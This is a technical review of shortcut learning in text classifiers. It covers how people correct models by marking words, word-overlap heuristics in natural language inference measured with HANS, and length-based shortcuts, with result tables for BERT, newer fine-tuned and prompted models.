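# Text shortcuts that feedback on single words cannot express

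## How people correct a text classifier by marking words

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text, such as "spam" to an email or "negative" to a film review. Developers usually train the program (the model) on labeled texts, adjusting it until its predictions match the labels, instead of writing its rules by hand. The model can learn any pattern that predicts the labels, including patterns unrelated to the task.

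A shortcut is a decision rule that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the task, and that fails when the data change. A well-known example comes from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts that researchers often use to test classifiers. One task is to separate posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, found that the word "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training texts, and that 99% of those texts belong to the atheism class. A model can score well by predicting "atheism" whenever "Posting" appears, although the word is unrelated to either subject.

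A person who notices this can mark the word and have the model ignore it. Much of the research on correcting classifiers relies on this kind of feedback, which suits shortcuts that consist of a single word. Other shortcuts consist of a relation between parts of the input, or of a property of the whole text, such as its length. The standard example comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. The premise that a blond child is kneeling on a couch entails that a child is on a couch, but not that the child has brown hair, so the second pair is labeled non-entailment (many datasets split this label into "contradiction" and "neutral"). A model may predict "entailment" merely because most words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise, and each of those words, taken alone, is a legitimate part of the task.

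A person has to know that the model used a word before they can mark it. An attribution score is a number given to each input word for how much it contributed to one prediction. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, describe a classifier of toxic comments that gave the sentence "I am gay" a 0.915 probability of being toxic, and the word "gay" accounted for most of the attribution. Marking "gay" as irrelevant to toxicity is an example of word-level feedback, in which a person marks the words that should or should not count towards a prediction. The feedback language is the set of all statements a person can make to the training system about what the model should or should not rely on. If the only control is a button for ignoring a word, the feedback language contains only one statement per word.

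### The correction loop

*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) describes the general procedure. People see an explanation of what the model does and respond to it, and developers use the responses to update the model. Developers can do this once, or repeat it so that people catch the worst faults first and finer ones later.

The earliest systems used models simple enough to need no separate explanation. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) traces the approach to EluciDebug, a prototype that sorted emails with a naive Bayes classifier. This classifier keeps a weight for each word in each class. EluciDebug displayed these weights, and users could raise or lower them directly, without retraining the model.

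A neural network has no comparable list of weights to display, so a separate method has to compute the attribution scores. The method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, LIME, does this from the outside, by running the classifier on altered versions of the text. Take a newsgroup post that the classifier has labelled "atheism". LIME generates thousands of copies of the post with random words missing and records the classifier's output for each copy. It then fits a small linear model that estimates this output from the words still present, choosing the weights that minimise

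Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the copies, where z is one copy and z′ is a row of ones and zeros that records which words of the original remain in it. The classifier's probability for "atheism" on that copy is f(z), and g(z′) is the linear model's estimate of that probability. The factor π(z) shrinks as the copy departs further from the original, so near-identical copies count most. A cap on the number of words in g, ten in the correction experiment, keeps the result readable. The weight of a word in g is its attribution score. If copies without "Posting" tend to get a lower probability of atheism, "Posting" gets a high score. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation built from the presence or absence of image patches cannot explain a model that labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro".

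The person then checks the predicted label and the highlighted words. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) distinguishes three cases. If the label and the words are both sensible, the person does nothing. If the label is wrong, the person supplies the right one. Word-level feedback is for the third case, in which the label is right but the highlighted words are irrelevant. Confirming the label would not correct the model, which already predicts it, so the person marks the irrelevant words instead. The system updates the model, picks another text and repeats the cycle until the budget runs out or the model is good enough.

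### The 20 Newsgroups experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people with no training in machine learning could repair the newsgroup classifier this way. It scored 94.0% on held-out posts from the same collection. To test it on other text, they gathered 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity. It scored 57.3% on these, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker looked at ten posts, with up to ten words highlighted in each, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers then deleted those words from the training data and trained a new classifier. The first round had ten workers and produced ten classifiers. Five new workers then inspected each of these, which produced 50 more classifiers, and a third round produced 250.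 None of the workers knew about the web pages.

Average accuracy on the web pages rose over the rounds of marking. A round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so repairing a classifier took about eleven minutes in total, split among three workers. Along an average path through the rounds, workers removed 200 words when an algorithm picked posts that together covered the important words, and 157 when the posts were picked at random. The algorithm's picks also led to better classifiers. Workers largely agreed on which words to remove. On average, at least half of them had selected 174 of the 200 words removed.

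A classifier trained on data that the researchers had cleaned by hand scored 69.0% on the web pages, well above the original, but only 88.6% on the newsgroup posts, where the original did better. Ordinary testing would not have revealed the fault, because anyone comparing the two on newsgroup accuracy would have kept the original.

The conditions were almost ideal for word-level feedback. The classifier's input features were single words, so deleting a word removed the feature entirely, and most adults can tell that "Host" is not a religious term.

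### Deletion, altered copies and penalties

Deletion works with any kind of model because it changes only the data. But it removes the word from texts where it mattered as well as from those where it was misleading. Liu and Avci tested a similar method, which replaces every term for a social identity in a set of Wikipedia comments with the same placeholder. Accuracy at spotting toxic comments fell from 95.5% to 93.9%. The F1 score, which combines the share of toxic comments caught with the share of flagged comments that are toxic, fell much further, from 0.728 to 0.607.

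Teso and Kersting keep the original text and add altered copies of it to the training set. For each marked word, their method creates a fixed number of copies that have the same label and differ from the original only at that word, which is randomised, exchanged for an alternative, or replaced with material from other training examples of the same class. If a person marks "Posting" in a post about atheism, the training set gains several versions of the post with something else in that place, all labelled "atheism". Because the label stays the same whatever replaces the word, training is less likely to give weight to what appears there. In a linear classifier with weight vector w, two such copies that both lie on the margin get the same score. If d is the difference between them, then w · d = 0, so changes in the direction of d don't affect the score.

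Their clearest accuracy figures come from pictures of clothing with a misleading grey patch in one corner. Adding one altered copy per picture raised accuracy from 48% to 82% on test pictures, where the shade of the patch was random. On the newsgroup posts, they used simulated users, who treated about a fifth of the words as relevant, and a related scheme for generating the extra examples. With corrections, the explanations picked out relevant words more reliably. The effect of corrections also depended on the type of model. In an experiment with small coloured images, corrections had little effect on one standard classifier and a clear effect on a variant that favours rules with few features.

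A penalty on attribution leaves the data as they are and changes the quantity that training minimises, known as the loss. For a single text, the version that Liu and Avci use can be written as

L = −Σₖ yₖ log pₖ + λ Σᵢ (aᵢ − tᵢ)²

The first sum is the usual classification loss, taken over the possible labels k. Here yₖ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, and pₖ is the probability the model gives label k. The second sum runs over the words of the text, where aᵢ is the attribution score of word i and tᵢ is the score the person wants it to have. For a marked word, tᵢ is 0. For an unmarked word, tᵢ equals aᵢ, so the word adds nothing to the loss. The number λ sets how much the marks count relative to getting the labels right. A marked word with a score of 0.27 adds about 0.07λ to the loss, and training can reduce that amount only by making the prediction depend less on the word,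 at least as the score measures it.

The idea goes back to Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Their attribution score is a gradient, the rate at which the model's log probabilities change when one input changes slightly. A table A of ones and zeros records which inputs the person has marked in each example, and the method penalises large gradients on those inputs. They considered forcing large gradients on relevant inputs instead, but decided against it because nobody knows in advance how large those should be. They preferred a penalty to deletion because people's marks may be imprecise, and the model can still use a penalised feature if the evidence for it is strong.

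In the toxicity example, the penalty lowered the predicted probability of toxicity for "I am gay" from 0.915 to 0.141, close to the 0.144 for "I am straight", and overall accuracy rose slightly, from 95.5% to 95.8%. Training took 30 minutes instead of one, though a coarser calculation of the scores cut this to six. The method also inherits any weakness of the scores. Ross and colleagues state that constraining explanations should change a model's behaviour if the explanations describe that behaviour faithfully.

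Deletion, altered copies and penalties need different resources and have different side effects, but they all start from a list of marked words. Switching from one to another therefore doesn't let people express anything more in their feedback.

### The 2021 survey and later work

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni searched for studies that used explanations to let people find and fix faults in language models and classifiers. They found 234 candidate papers, and their survey covers 15 studies. Thirteen dealt with classifying single texts, and five used the 20 Newsgroups dataset. The counts below for each form of feedback add up to 19 because four studies combined two forms.

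| What the person does | Studies |
|---|---|
| Marks words as relevant or irrelevant | 6 |
| Confirms or corrects labels | 6 |
| Adjusts the importance scores of words | 2 |
| Judges features inside the network | 1 |
| Judges rules that the system has extracted | 1 |
| Points to the parts of a table and question that matter | 1 |
| Writes out the reasoning behind a label | 1 |
| Scores training examples for relevance | 1 |

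Allowing for overlap, words are the most common object of feedback, with seven studies letting people mark them, adjust their scores or do both. This is partly a matter of convenience, because lay participants can understand highlighted words in a topic classifier and say which ones do not belong, while a task such as parsing requires linguists. The survey also cites a criticism that simple preprocessing, such as stripping punctuation, would have removed many of the faults in these experiments.

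Only one of the 15 studies in the survey dealt with NLI, and its participants scored training examples instead of words. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni write that faults in ordinary text classification usually come from particular words, whereas faults in NLI concern syntactic heuristics that link premise and hypothesis, so word-level feedback "may not be helpful, and more advanced methods may be needed". This was a judgement about an open problem, and none of the studies had tested it.

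Later work has improved the tools but mostly left this limit in place. Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, found that penalties on feature importance had become the dominant way to train on highlighted words. They also state the limit more firmly, saying that highlights convey only how important parts of the input are. Lee, Kadakia and colleagues (2022), in *XMD*, built an open-source program in which a user clicks on a word to add or remove it, either in one text or across the whole dataset. The program then retrains the model with a penalty. They tested it on sentiment and hate speech, using existing annotations and word lists in place of users. A sentiment model trained on short film snippets improved from 82.0% to as much as 94.5% on a different set of film reviews, but a hate-speech model fell from 64.5% to 62.3% on posts from the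 social network Gab when the penalty covered only texts it had classified correctly.

Such tests on data from a different source had been scarce. *ER-Test* (2022), a framework for evaluating attribution penalties, calls the earlier ones "relatively small-scale" and proposes a wider set. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained four kinds of model on highlighted words across six datasets, one of them for NLI, and found gains that depended on the task and the model.

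Marked words also remain the usual form of feedback in studies of users. In two of the three experiments that Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) report in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, participants worked with a topic classifier, and the richer form of feedback was to adjust its list of relevant words. Participants thought the classifier grew more accurate over time when its accuracy had not changed, which is a reason to distrust a user's impression that a correction has worked. *UNMASK* (2026) replaces marked words with executable expressions, written by a language model, that describe suspected shortcuts. A further stage checks whether those shortcuts affect the classifier's predictions.

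For NLI, the closest test is *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021). It used about 550,000 sentence pairs whose labels annotators had explained, in writing or by highlighting words, and trained BERT, a widely used language model, to direct more of its attention to the words in those explanations. Unlike people correcting a classifier, the annotators had never seen the model's attribution scores, and they picked out words that should count rather than words to ignore. Earlier attempts to train NLI models on human explanations had mostly brought no improvement, and *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models* (2022) lists some studies that found an improvement and others that did not. In the 2021 study, accuracy on the standard test set rose from 89.77% to 90.17%.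 Shuffling the target words made the model worse than it was with no supervision from explanations, so the choice of words mattered.

HANS is a test set built so that overlap shortcuts give the wrong answer on half of its examples, so a model that always followed them would score 50%. Accuracy on HANS rose from 56.83% to 58.42%, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for testing on several datasets.

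## Word overlap between premise and hypothesis

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, introduced HANS, the test set on which highlighted words did not reliably improve BERT's performance. They suspected that NLI models answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. They distinguished three versions of this shortcut, which they call heuristics, by how much of the premise's word order and structure the hypothesis keeps.

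The lexical overlap heuristic predicts entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, in any order. It correctly predicts that "The lawyer was advised by the actor" entails "The actor advised the lawyer", but it also predicts that "The doctors visited the lawyer" entails "The lawyer visited the doctors", which is wrong because the second sentence reverses who visited whom.

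The subsequence heuristic predicts entailment whenever the hypothesis appears in the premise as an unbroken run of words. It correctly predicts that "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" entails "Tourists helped the lawyer". But it also predicts that "The senator near the lawyer danced" entails "The lawyer danced", which is wrong because the subject of "danced" is the senator.

The constituent heuristic predicts entailment whenever the hypothesis is a complete branch of the premise's parse tree, the diagram that shows how words group into phrases and clauses. It correctly predicts that "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted" entails "The judges shouted", but it also predicts that "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" entails "The actor slept", even though the actor may not have slept.

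Each heuristic is a special case of the one before:

complete branch of the premise ⇒ unbroken run of its words ⇒ only words from the premise

A complete branch of a parse tree is always an unbroken run of words in the sentence, and any such run in the premise contains only premise words. A model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic will therefore also make every mistake that the two narrower heuristics predict, so a wrong answer to the "if" sentence could come from any of the three. The reverse does not hold, because premise words can be rearranged so that they no longer form a run, and a run need not be a complete branch. For example, "The lawyer danced" is a run of words in the senator sentence but not a branch, because "the lawyer" belongs with "near".

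### Why training data favour the heuristics

MNLI is a crowdsourced training set for NLI, with 392,702 sentence pairs from several genres. McCoy and colleagues counted the pairs to which each heuristic applies. They found that 2,158 pairs support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 contradict it, 1,274 support the subsequence heuristic and 72 contradict it, and 1,004 support the constituent heuristic and 58 contradict it. The lexical overlap counts include the subsequence pairs, which in turn include the constituent pairs.

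"Entailment" is thus the right answer for 89% of the pairs with complete overlap and about 95% of those that fit either narrower heuristic, compared with roughly a third of MNLI as a whole. Of the overlap pairs that are not subsequence pairs, 884 support the heuristic and 189 contradict it. So even when the hypothesis rearranges the premise's words, "entailment" is right 82% of the time, and a model loses little accuracy by ignoring their order.

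Many of the contradicting pairs are also weak evidence against the overlap heuristic. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning a second shortcut, which predicts contradiction whenever only the premise is negated, and keep using the overlap heuristic for everything else. That leaves 128 pairs, such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency", compared with 2,158 that support the heuristic.

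Pairs with complete overlap make up only 0.6% of MNLI, so a model's preference for overlap probably also comes from pairs in which most of the words recur, which these counts leave out. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces an NLI dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, tests a rule based only on Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words the two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words across both. The rule assigns entailment to the pairs with the highest similarity, contradiction to those in the middle and neutral to those with the lowest. It reached an F1 score of 56.95% on the unfiltered data, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three labels. After filtering, it scored 54.09% on the normal version of the dataset and 39.66% on the hard version.

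McCoy and colleagues had conjectured that any crowdsourced NLI dataset would favor the heuristics, because counterexamples were rare even in MNLI, which covers a range of genres. The *SEA-NLI* figures fit that conjecture and also indicate that dataset builders can filter out much of the pattern.

### How HANS separates the heuristics from the task

Ordinary test data cannot show whether a model relies on overlap, because the overlap heuristics usually give the right answer on that data too. McCoy and colleagues therefore generated sentence pairs from templates. One template for the subsequence heuristic pairs the premise "The N₁ P the N₂ V" with the hypothesis "The N₂ V", where N is a noun, P a preposition and V a verb. It produces pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran".

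HANS has ten templates for each heuristic, five in which the premise entails the hypothesis and five in which it does not. Each template supplies 1,000 pairs, for a total of 10,000 examples per heuristic and 30,000 in all. The researchers made sure that no lexical overlap example is also a subsequence example and that no subsequence example is also a constituent example.

Two controls rule out simpler explanations for a model's answers. A model could reject "The book read the student" because books do not read, so the researchers chose a vocabulary in which every noun is a plausible subject or object of the verbs used with it. The second control concerns verbs that can take either a noun or a clause. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model could hardly learn this from training data that only used "believe" with a noun.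 The researchers therefore used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each construction the template needs.

HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between contradiction and neutral was often unclear for these sentences. For models with three labels, McCoy and colleagues took the highest-scoring label and counted contradiction or neutral as non-entailment. Every HANS pair has complete word overlap, so a model that relied on overlap alone would get all the entailment pairs right and all the others wrong. Results must be broken down by label to distinguish such a model from one that guesses.

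### The results of 2019

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. Decomposable Attention (DA) matches words across the two sentences without using word order. ESIM reads each sentence as a sequence, and SPINN combines words into phrases along a parse tree. BERT had already learned from a very large body of text before the researchers fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on MNLI. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent.

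| Model | MNLI | Entailment: overlap | Entailment: subsequence | Entailment: constituent | Non-entailment: overlap | Non-entailment: subsequence | Non-entailment: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

All four models answered "entailment" to almost everything in HANS. They did not do this on MNLI, where doing so would have scored about a third, so something common to HANS pairs must cause it. Complete word overlap is the obvious candidate. Results for the 15 kinds of non-entailment pair show the exceptions (accuracy in percent).

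| Heuristic | Premise → hypothesis that does not follow | DA | ESIM | SPINN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Overlap | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25 |
| Overlap | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw → The banker called the tourists | 4 | 4 | 6 | 18 |
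| Overlap | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists → The presidents saw the tourists | 0 | 0 | 1 | 39 |
| Overlap | The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subsequence | The managers heard the secretary resigned → The managers heard the secretary | 4 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Subsequence | The managers near the scientist shouted → The scientist shouted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
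| Subsequence | The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor → The senator saw the actor | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Subsequence | The senators paid in the office danced → The senators paid in the office | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Subsequence | Before the actors presented the doctors arrived → The actors presented the doctors | 2 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Constituent | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor → The senators ran | 14 | 2 | 29 | 50 |
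| Constituent | Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned → The doctors resigned | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Constituent | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker → The lawyer saw the banker | 0 | 0 | 1 | 22 |
| Constituent | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author → The athletes saw the author | 1 | 3 | 20 | 1 |
| Constituent | Probably the artists saw the authors → The artists saw the authors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

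BERT scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object. When the premise was passive, it always accepted the hypothesis, scoring 100% on pairs where entailment holds and 0% on pairs where it does not. Its successes were narrow. It rejected the clause directly after words such as "if" or "unless" half the time, but never rejected the main clause in such sentences, which is just as uncertain. Among the overlap pairs, it did best on sentences with "and", correctly rejecting 39% of the hypotheses that did not follow, but it also wrongly rejected 23% of those that did.

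The templates produce some awkward English, and people found HANS hard too. Workers on Mechanical Turk averaged 76%, against 92% for the same population on MNLI in earlier work, while three linguists averaged 97%. The workers' average excludes 105 participants who failed the control questions, leaving 95. But the workers were about equally accurate on both labels, with 75% correct on entailment and 77% on non-entailment, so difficulty alone does not explain the models' one-sided errors. BERT also made the same kind of error on a separate, existing test set of comparisons, in which the hypothesis swaps the two things compared. It got every entailment pair right but only 26% to 28% of the others.

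### Architecture or training data

A model might fail on HANS because it cannot represent the difference between two arrangements of the same words, or because MNLI contains too little evidence that the difference matters. DA's architecture is enough to explain its failure on swapped subjects and objects, since it ignores word order and so represents both sentences identically. SPINN's results also suggest that architecture plays a role. It was trained on the same data as DA and ESIM but did better on subsequences and constituents, where a parse tree helps. MNLI must therefore contain some evidence against the heuristics, which SPINN was better able to learn from.

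BERT's failure is harder to blame on its architecture. Earlier tests found that the same version of BERT does well on subject-verb agreement, which requires telling a sentence's subject from its object. Yet it scored 0% on pairs that swap the subject and object. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT probably had the grammatical information, and that training on MNLI had not taught it how to use that information to judge entailment. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, the three models that can use word order scored at least 90% on every part of HANS.

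The length of training also matters. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, trained for the usual three passes through MNLI, but noted that continuing beyond ten passes improved BERT's HANS scores significantly. Since the architecture and data stay the same, BERT probably does learn from the few MNLI pairs that contradict the shortcut, but slowly. For models that can represent word order, the training data therefore seem to be the main cause, while the architecture and the length of training affect how much a model learns from the rare counterexamples.

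### Fine-tuned models in 2025 and 2026

The 2019 scores come from models that are now old, but fine-tuning on ordinary NLI data still produces the same pattern. HANS remains a common way to measure it. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025), for example, uses it to test a Llama-2 model. Min and colleagues repeated the BERT experiment with current software. Averaged over ten runs, BERT scored 84% on MNLI and 52% on HANS, and it labeled about 95% of the HANS pairs "entailment".

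Newer small models do no better. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (Kannangara and Dutta, 2026) studies distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger model's predictions. With standard distillation, small models from the DeBERTa-v3 and Qwen2.5 families reached about 82% on MNLI but about 52% on HANS.

Larger models improve, though by less than their MNLI scores would suggest. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of up to 32 billion parameters on 128 examples. In the OPT family, HANS accuracy rose steadily with size, from 51.7% at 2.7 billion parameters to 59.3% at 30 billion. The largest OLMo2 model scored 61.5% after training on MNLI and 66.7% after training on SNLI, an older NLI dataset. The standard deviation between runs was around seven points for some of the larger models.

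*Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives results by label for two more models fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI. Llama 3.1 8B got 99.9% of the HANS entailment pairs and 39.2% of the non-entailment pairs right. Qwen 2.5 7B got 99.2% and 45.1%. BERT in 2019 averaged 12% on the non-entailment pairs across the three heuristics, so the newer models reject far more of these hypotheses, though they still accept more than half.

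| Model | Training or prompting | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | fine-tuned | 84 | 52 | Min and colleagues |
| DeBERTa-v3-xsmall | distilled | 82.0 | 52.3 | Kannangara and Dutta |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | distilled | 81.9 | 51.7 | Kannangara and Dutta |
| OPT-30B | fine-tuned, 128 examples | 89.0 | 59.3 | Boglioni and colleagues |
| OLMo2-32B | fine-tuned, 128 examples | 87.4 | 61.5 | Boglioni and colleagues |
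| Llama 3.1 8B | fine-tuned, small subset | 92.0 | 69.6 | Gao and colleagues |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | fine-tuned, small subset | 92.8 | 72.2 | Gao and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | prompted only | 91 | 82 | Min and colleagues |

The MNLI scores are only roughly comparable across rows because some of these experiments used two labels instead of three. The HANS scores all use two labels.

More training data may help. Kannangara and Dutta used their own method to train small models on between 5,000 and 50,000 MNLI examples. Over that range, DeBERTa-v3's HANS score rose from 52.0% to 68.2% and Qwen2.5's from 53.2% to 66.2%, while MNLI accuracy rose by only about four points. Their method also adds paraphrases of every example, which change the overlap between premise and hypothesis, so the improvement may not come from the extra MNLI pairs.

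HANS shows that a model behaves as though it relied on overlap. *UNMASK* provides more direct evidence. Its automated search, which started without a list of known shortcuts, also found overlap in BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, after training on MNLI. It confirmed that the models depended on overlap by editing the pattern out of sentence pairs and measuring how the predictions changed.

### Prompted models

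A prompted model answers from instructions, without further training on NLI data, so it has less opportunity to learn the shortcut from MNLI. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight such models on 3,000 HANS pairs for each heuristic. GPT-4 rejected 100% of the false hypotheses in the overlap group, and Gemini-Pro rejected 97.7%. This group includes the swapped subjects and objects on which BERT had scored 0%. By 2024, the crude version of the shortcut, which ignores word order, had almost disappeared in the strongest prompted models.

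In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025), Denning, Guo and colleagues looked for the information needed to reject such swaps by comparing four language models' internal representations of sentence pairs. The similarity of two representations depended on the sentences' syntax, not on whether the same person did the same thing to the same other person. Some attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, did track these roles reliably. A model can therefore hold the information needed to reject a swap even if that information only weakly influences the overall representation. This resembles the explanation McCoy and colleagues gave for BERT.

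Errors on subsequences and constituents lasted longer. GPT-4 rejected 73.5% of the false subsequence hypotheses and 80% of the false constituent ones, while Gemini-Pro rejected fewer than half of each. Given the premise that a manager near a professor had recommended some bankers, and asked to reason step by step, Gemini-Pro concluded that the professor had recommended them. Its reason was that the two statements were "syntactically identical". Some mistakes of this kind may not come from overlap, since some of the subsequence sentences resemble ones that people misread in psycholinguistic experiments.

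Weaker models of the time behaved much like BERT. Llama-2-Chat-13B accepted over 95% of the true hypotheses in every group, but rejected only 6% of the false subsequence hypotheses and 0.8% of the false constituent ones. Step-by-step reasoning made it reject more constituent hypotheses, both true and false, without making it better at distinguishing them. Its accuracy rose from 0.8% to 41.7% on the false ones but fell from 95.9% to 53.9% on the true ones, so the average of the two stayed at about 48%. The same kind of reasoning raised GPT-4's accuracy on the false constituent hypotheses from 80% to 94% with almost no loss on the true ones, although it got worse on false subsequences.

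The same ambiguity affects the GPT-4o result. Min and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS when given only the sentences, and 87% when the prompt also contained a graph of each sentence's meaning. The graphs made small differences in wording easier to notice, and GPT-4o rejected more hypotheses on both HANS and MNLI. Its accuracy on MNLI fell from 91% to 75%. A higher HANS score is evidence of less reliance on overlap only if accuracy does not fall on the entailment pairs or on ordinary NLI data.

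A milder effect may also persist outside HANS. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that prompted models tended to do worse on inference pairs with less word overlap. This is weaker evidence than HANS provides, because accuracy was also lower on longer sentences, and pairs that share few words may simply be harder.

Success on HANS does not guarantee success on other tests either. Boglioni and colleagues also tested their models on PAWS, which contains sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. The 30-billion-parameter OPT model, which scored 86.0% on MNLI after training on SNLI, scored 49.7% on PAWS, no better than guessing. OLMo2-32B scored 69.6%. After allowing for accuracy on the original task, they found no consistent relation between improvements on different test sets.

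GPT-4 and GPT-4o are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so their scores probably overstate the errors a current prompted model would make. The fine-tuned results are more relevant to people who correct classifiers, because a classifier trained on a few thousand labelled pairs is still likely to learn the overlap shortcut.

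## Length, position and sentence patterns

Besides word overlap, a model can compute other properties from its input as a whole. Researchers have found similar shortcuts based on the length of a text, the position of an answer in a list and the grammatical pattern of a sentence.

### Length as a clue to the label

To use a length shortcut, a model only has to estimate a text's word count, then predict one label above some threshold and the other below it. Every word adds the same amount to the count, so the shortcut doesn't depend on any particular word.

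A classifier can use length as a shortcut when the texts of one class tend to be longer. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) reports such a gap in Ax-to-Grind, a collection of 10,083 Urdu news articles in which the fake articles average 117 words and the real ones 35. Haroon attributes the gap to how the collection came about, because genuine breaking news tends to be brief, while invented stories often read like opinion pieces. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, reached an F1 score of 0.929 on held-out articles after fine-tuning on this collection.

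Haroon then applied the model to Notri-Fact, a collection of 13,388 Urdu articles in which half are fake and both classes average 160 to 170 words. A length rule learned from Ax-to-Grind would call nearly all of these fake. The model labeled 13,350 of them fake, or 99.7%, and its accuracy was 50.1%. In the opposite direction, a model trained on Notri-Fact scored 0.771 on Ax-to-Grind. (Haroon gives the F1 score of the failed transfer as 0.005, averaged over the two classes. That figure fits the "real" class alone, and the average should be about 0.34.)

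The two collections also differ in topics and sources, so the collapse alone does not prove that length caused it. As a control, Haroon cut every Ax-to-Grind article to 50 words and trained a new model, whose F1 score fell only from 0.929 to 0.922. The cut does not remove the shortcut entirely, because many real articles are shorter than 50 words while long fake ones end up at exactly 50. But the small drop suggests that the model had learned more than length. Half the Ax-to-Grind articles have 39 tokens (words or pieces of words) or fewer, and only a tenth have more than 193, so a minority of very long fakes probably accounts for much of the gap in averages. A model could classify short articles by their content and still label any long article fake, and nearly all Notri-Fact articles are long compared with those in Ax-to-Grind. Shortening the Notri-Fact articles and checking whether the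 predictions change would test this directly, but Haroon did not do so.

Haroon's other experiments are weaker evidence about length. Models trained on one of two English news collections and tested on the other got about 50% accuracy in both directions. However, Haroon cut every text to 256 tokens, and articles average 1,127 tokens in one collection and 558 in the other, so the models saw most articles at the same length. A more likely cause is that one collection takes all its real news from Reuters, which lets a model learn the agency's style.

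In the sarcasm experiments, ironic and non-ironic tweets both average 14 words, so a model trained on them had no length gap to learn. Haroon says in one passage that transfer from these tweets to forum posts collapsed and in another that it was unfinished, so it cannot be used as evidence. Sarcastic forum posts are shorter than the others, at 42 words against 56, so a strict length rule learned from them would have called almost every tweet sarcastic. A model trained on the forum posts scored 0.642 on the tweets, not far below the 0.688 of a model trained on tweets. A moderate length gap in the training data therefore does not always produce a length shortcut.

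### When length is partly legitimate

Length should have no bearing on whether news is fake, but it does carry some information about how well a person speaks a language. Fluent learners say more. Gao, Gales and Knill (2026), in *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*, therefore compare the model with human examiners. They say that a shortcut is present when

ρ(ŷ, z) ≫ ρ(y, z)

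Here ŷ stands for the model's scores, y for the examiners' marks, z for a measurable property such as the number of words, and ρ for Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two lists rank the same items. It is 1 when the rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

The test used recordings of English learners answering open questions. One automatic marker, built on the language model ModernBERT, used transcripts from a speech recognizer. For comparison, Qwen2.5-72B, a general language model, marked the same transcripts from a prompt, without any training on examiners' marks.

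| Source of the scores | Correlation with examiners' marks | With word count | With number of different words | With recognizer's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners | 1.000 | 0.659 | 0.680 | 0.657 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 0.761 | 0.874 | 0.911 | 0.655 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted only | 0.755 | 0.733 | 0.792 | 0.719 |

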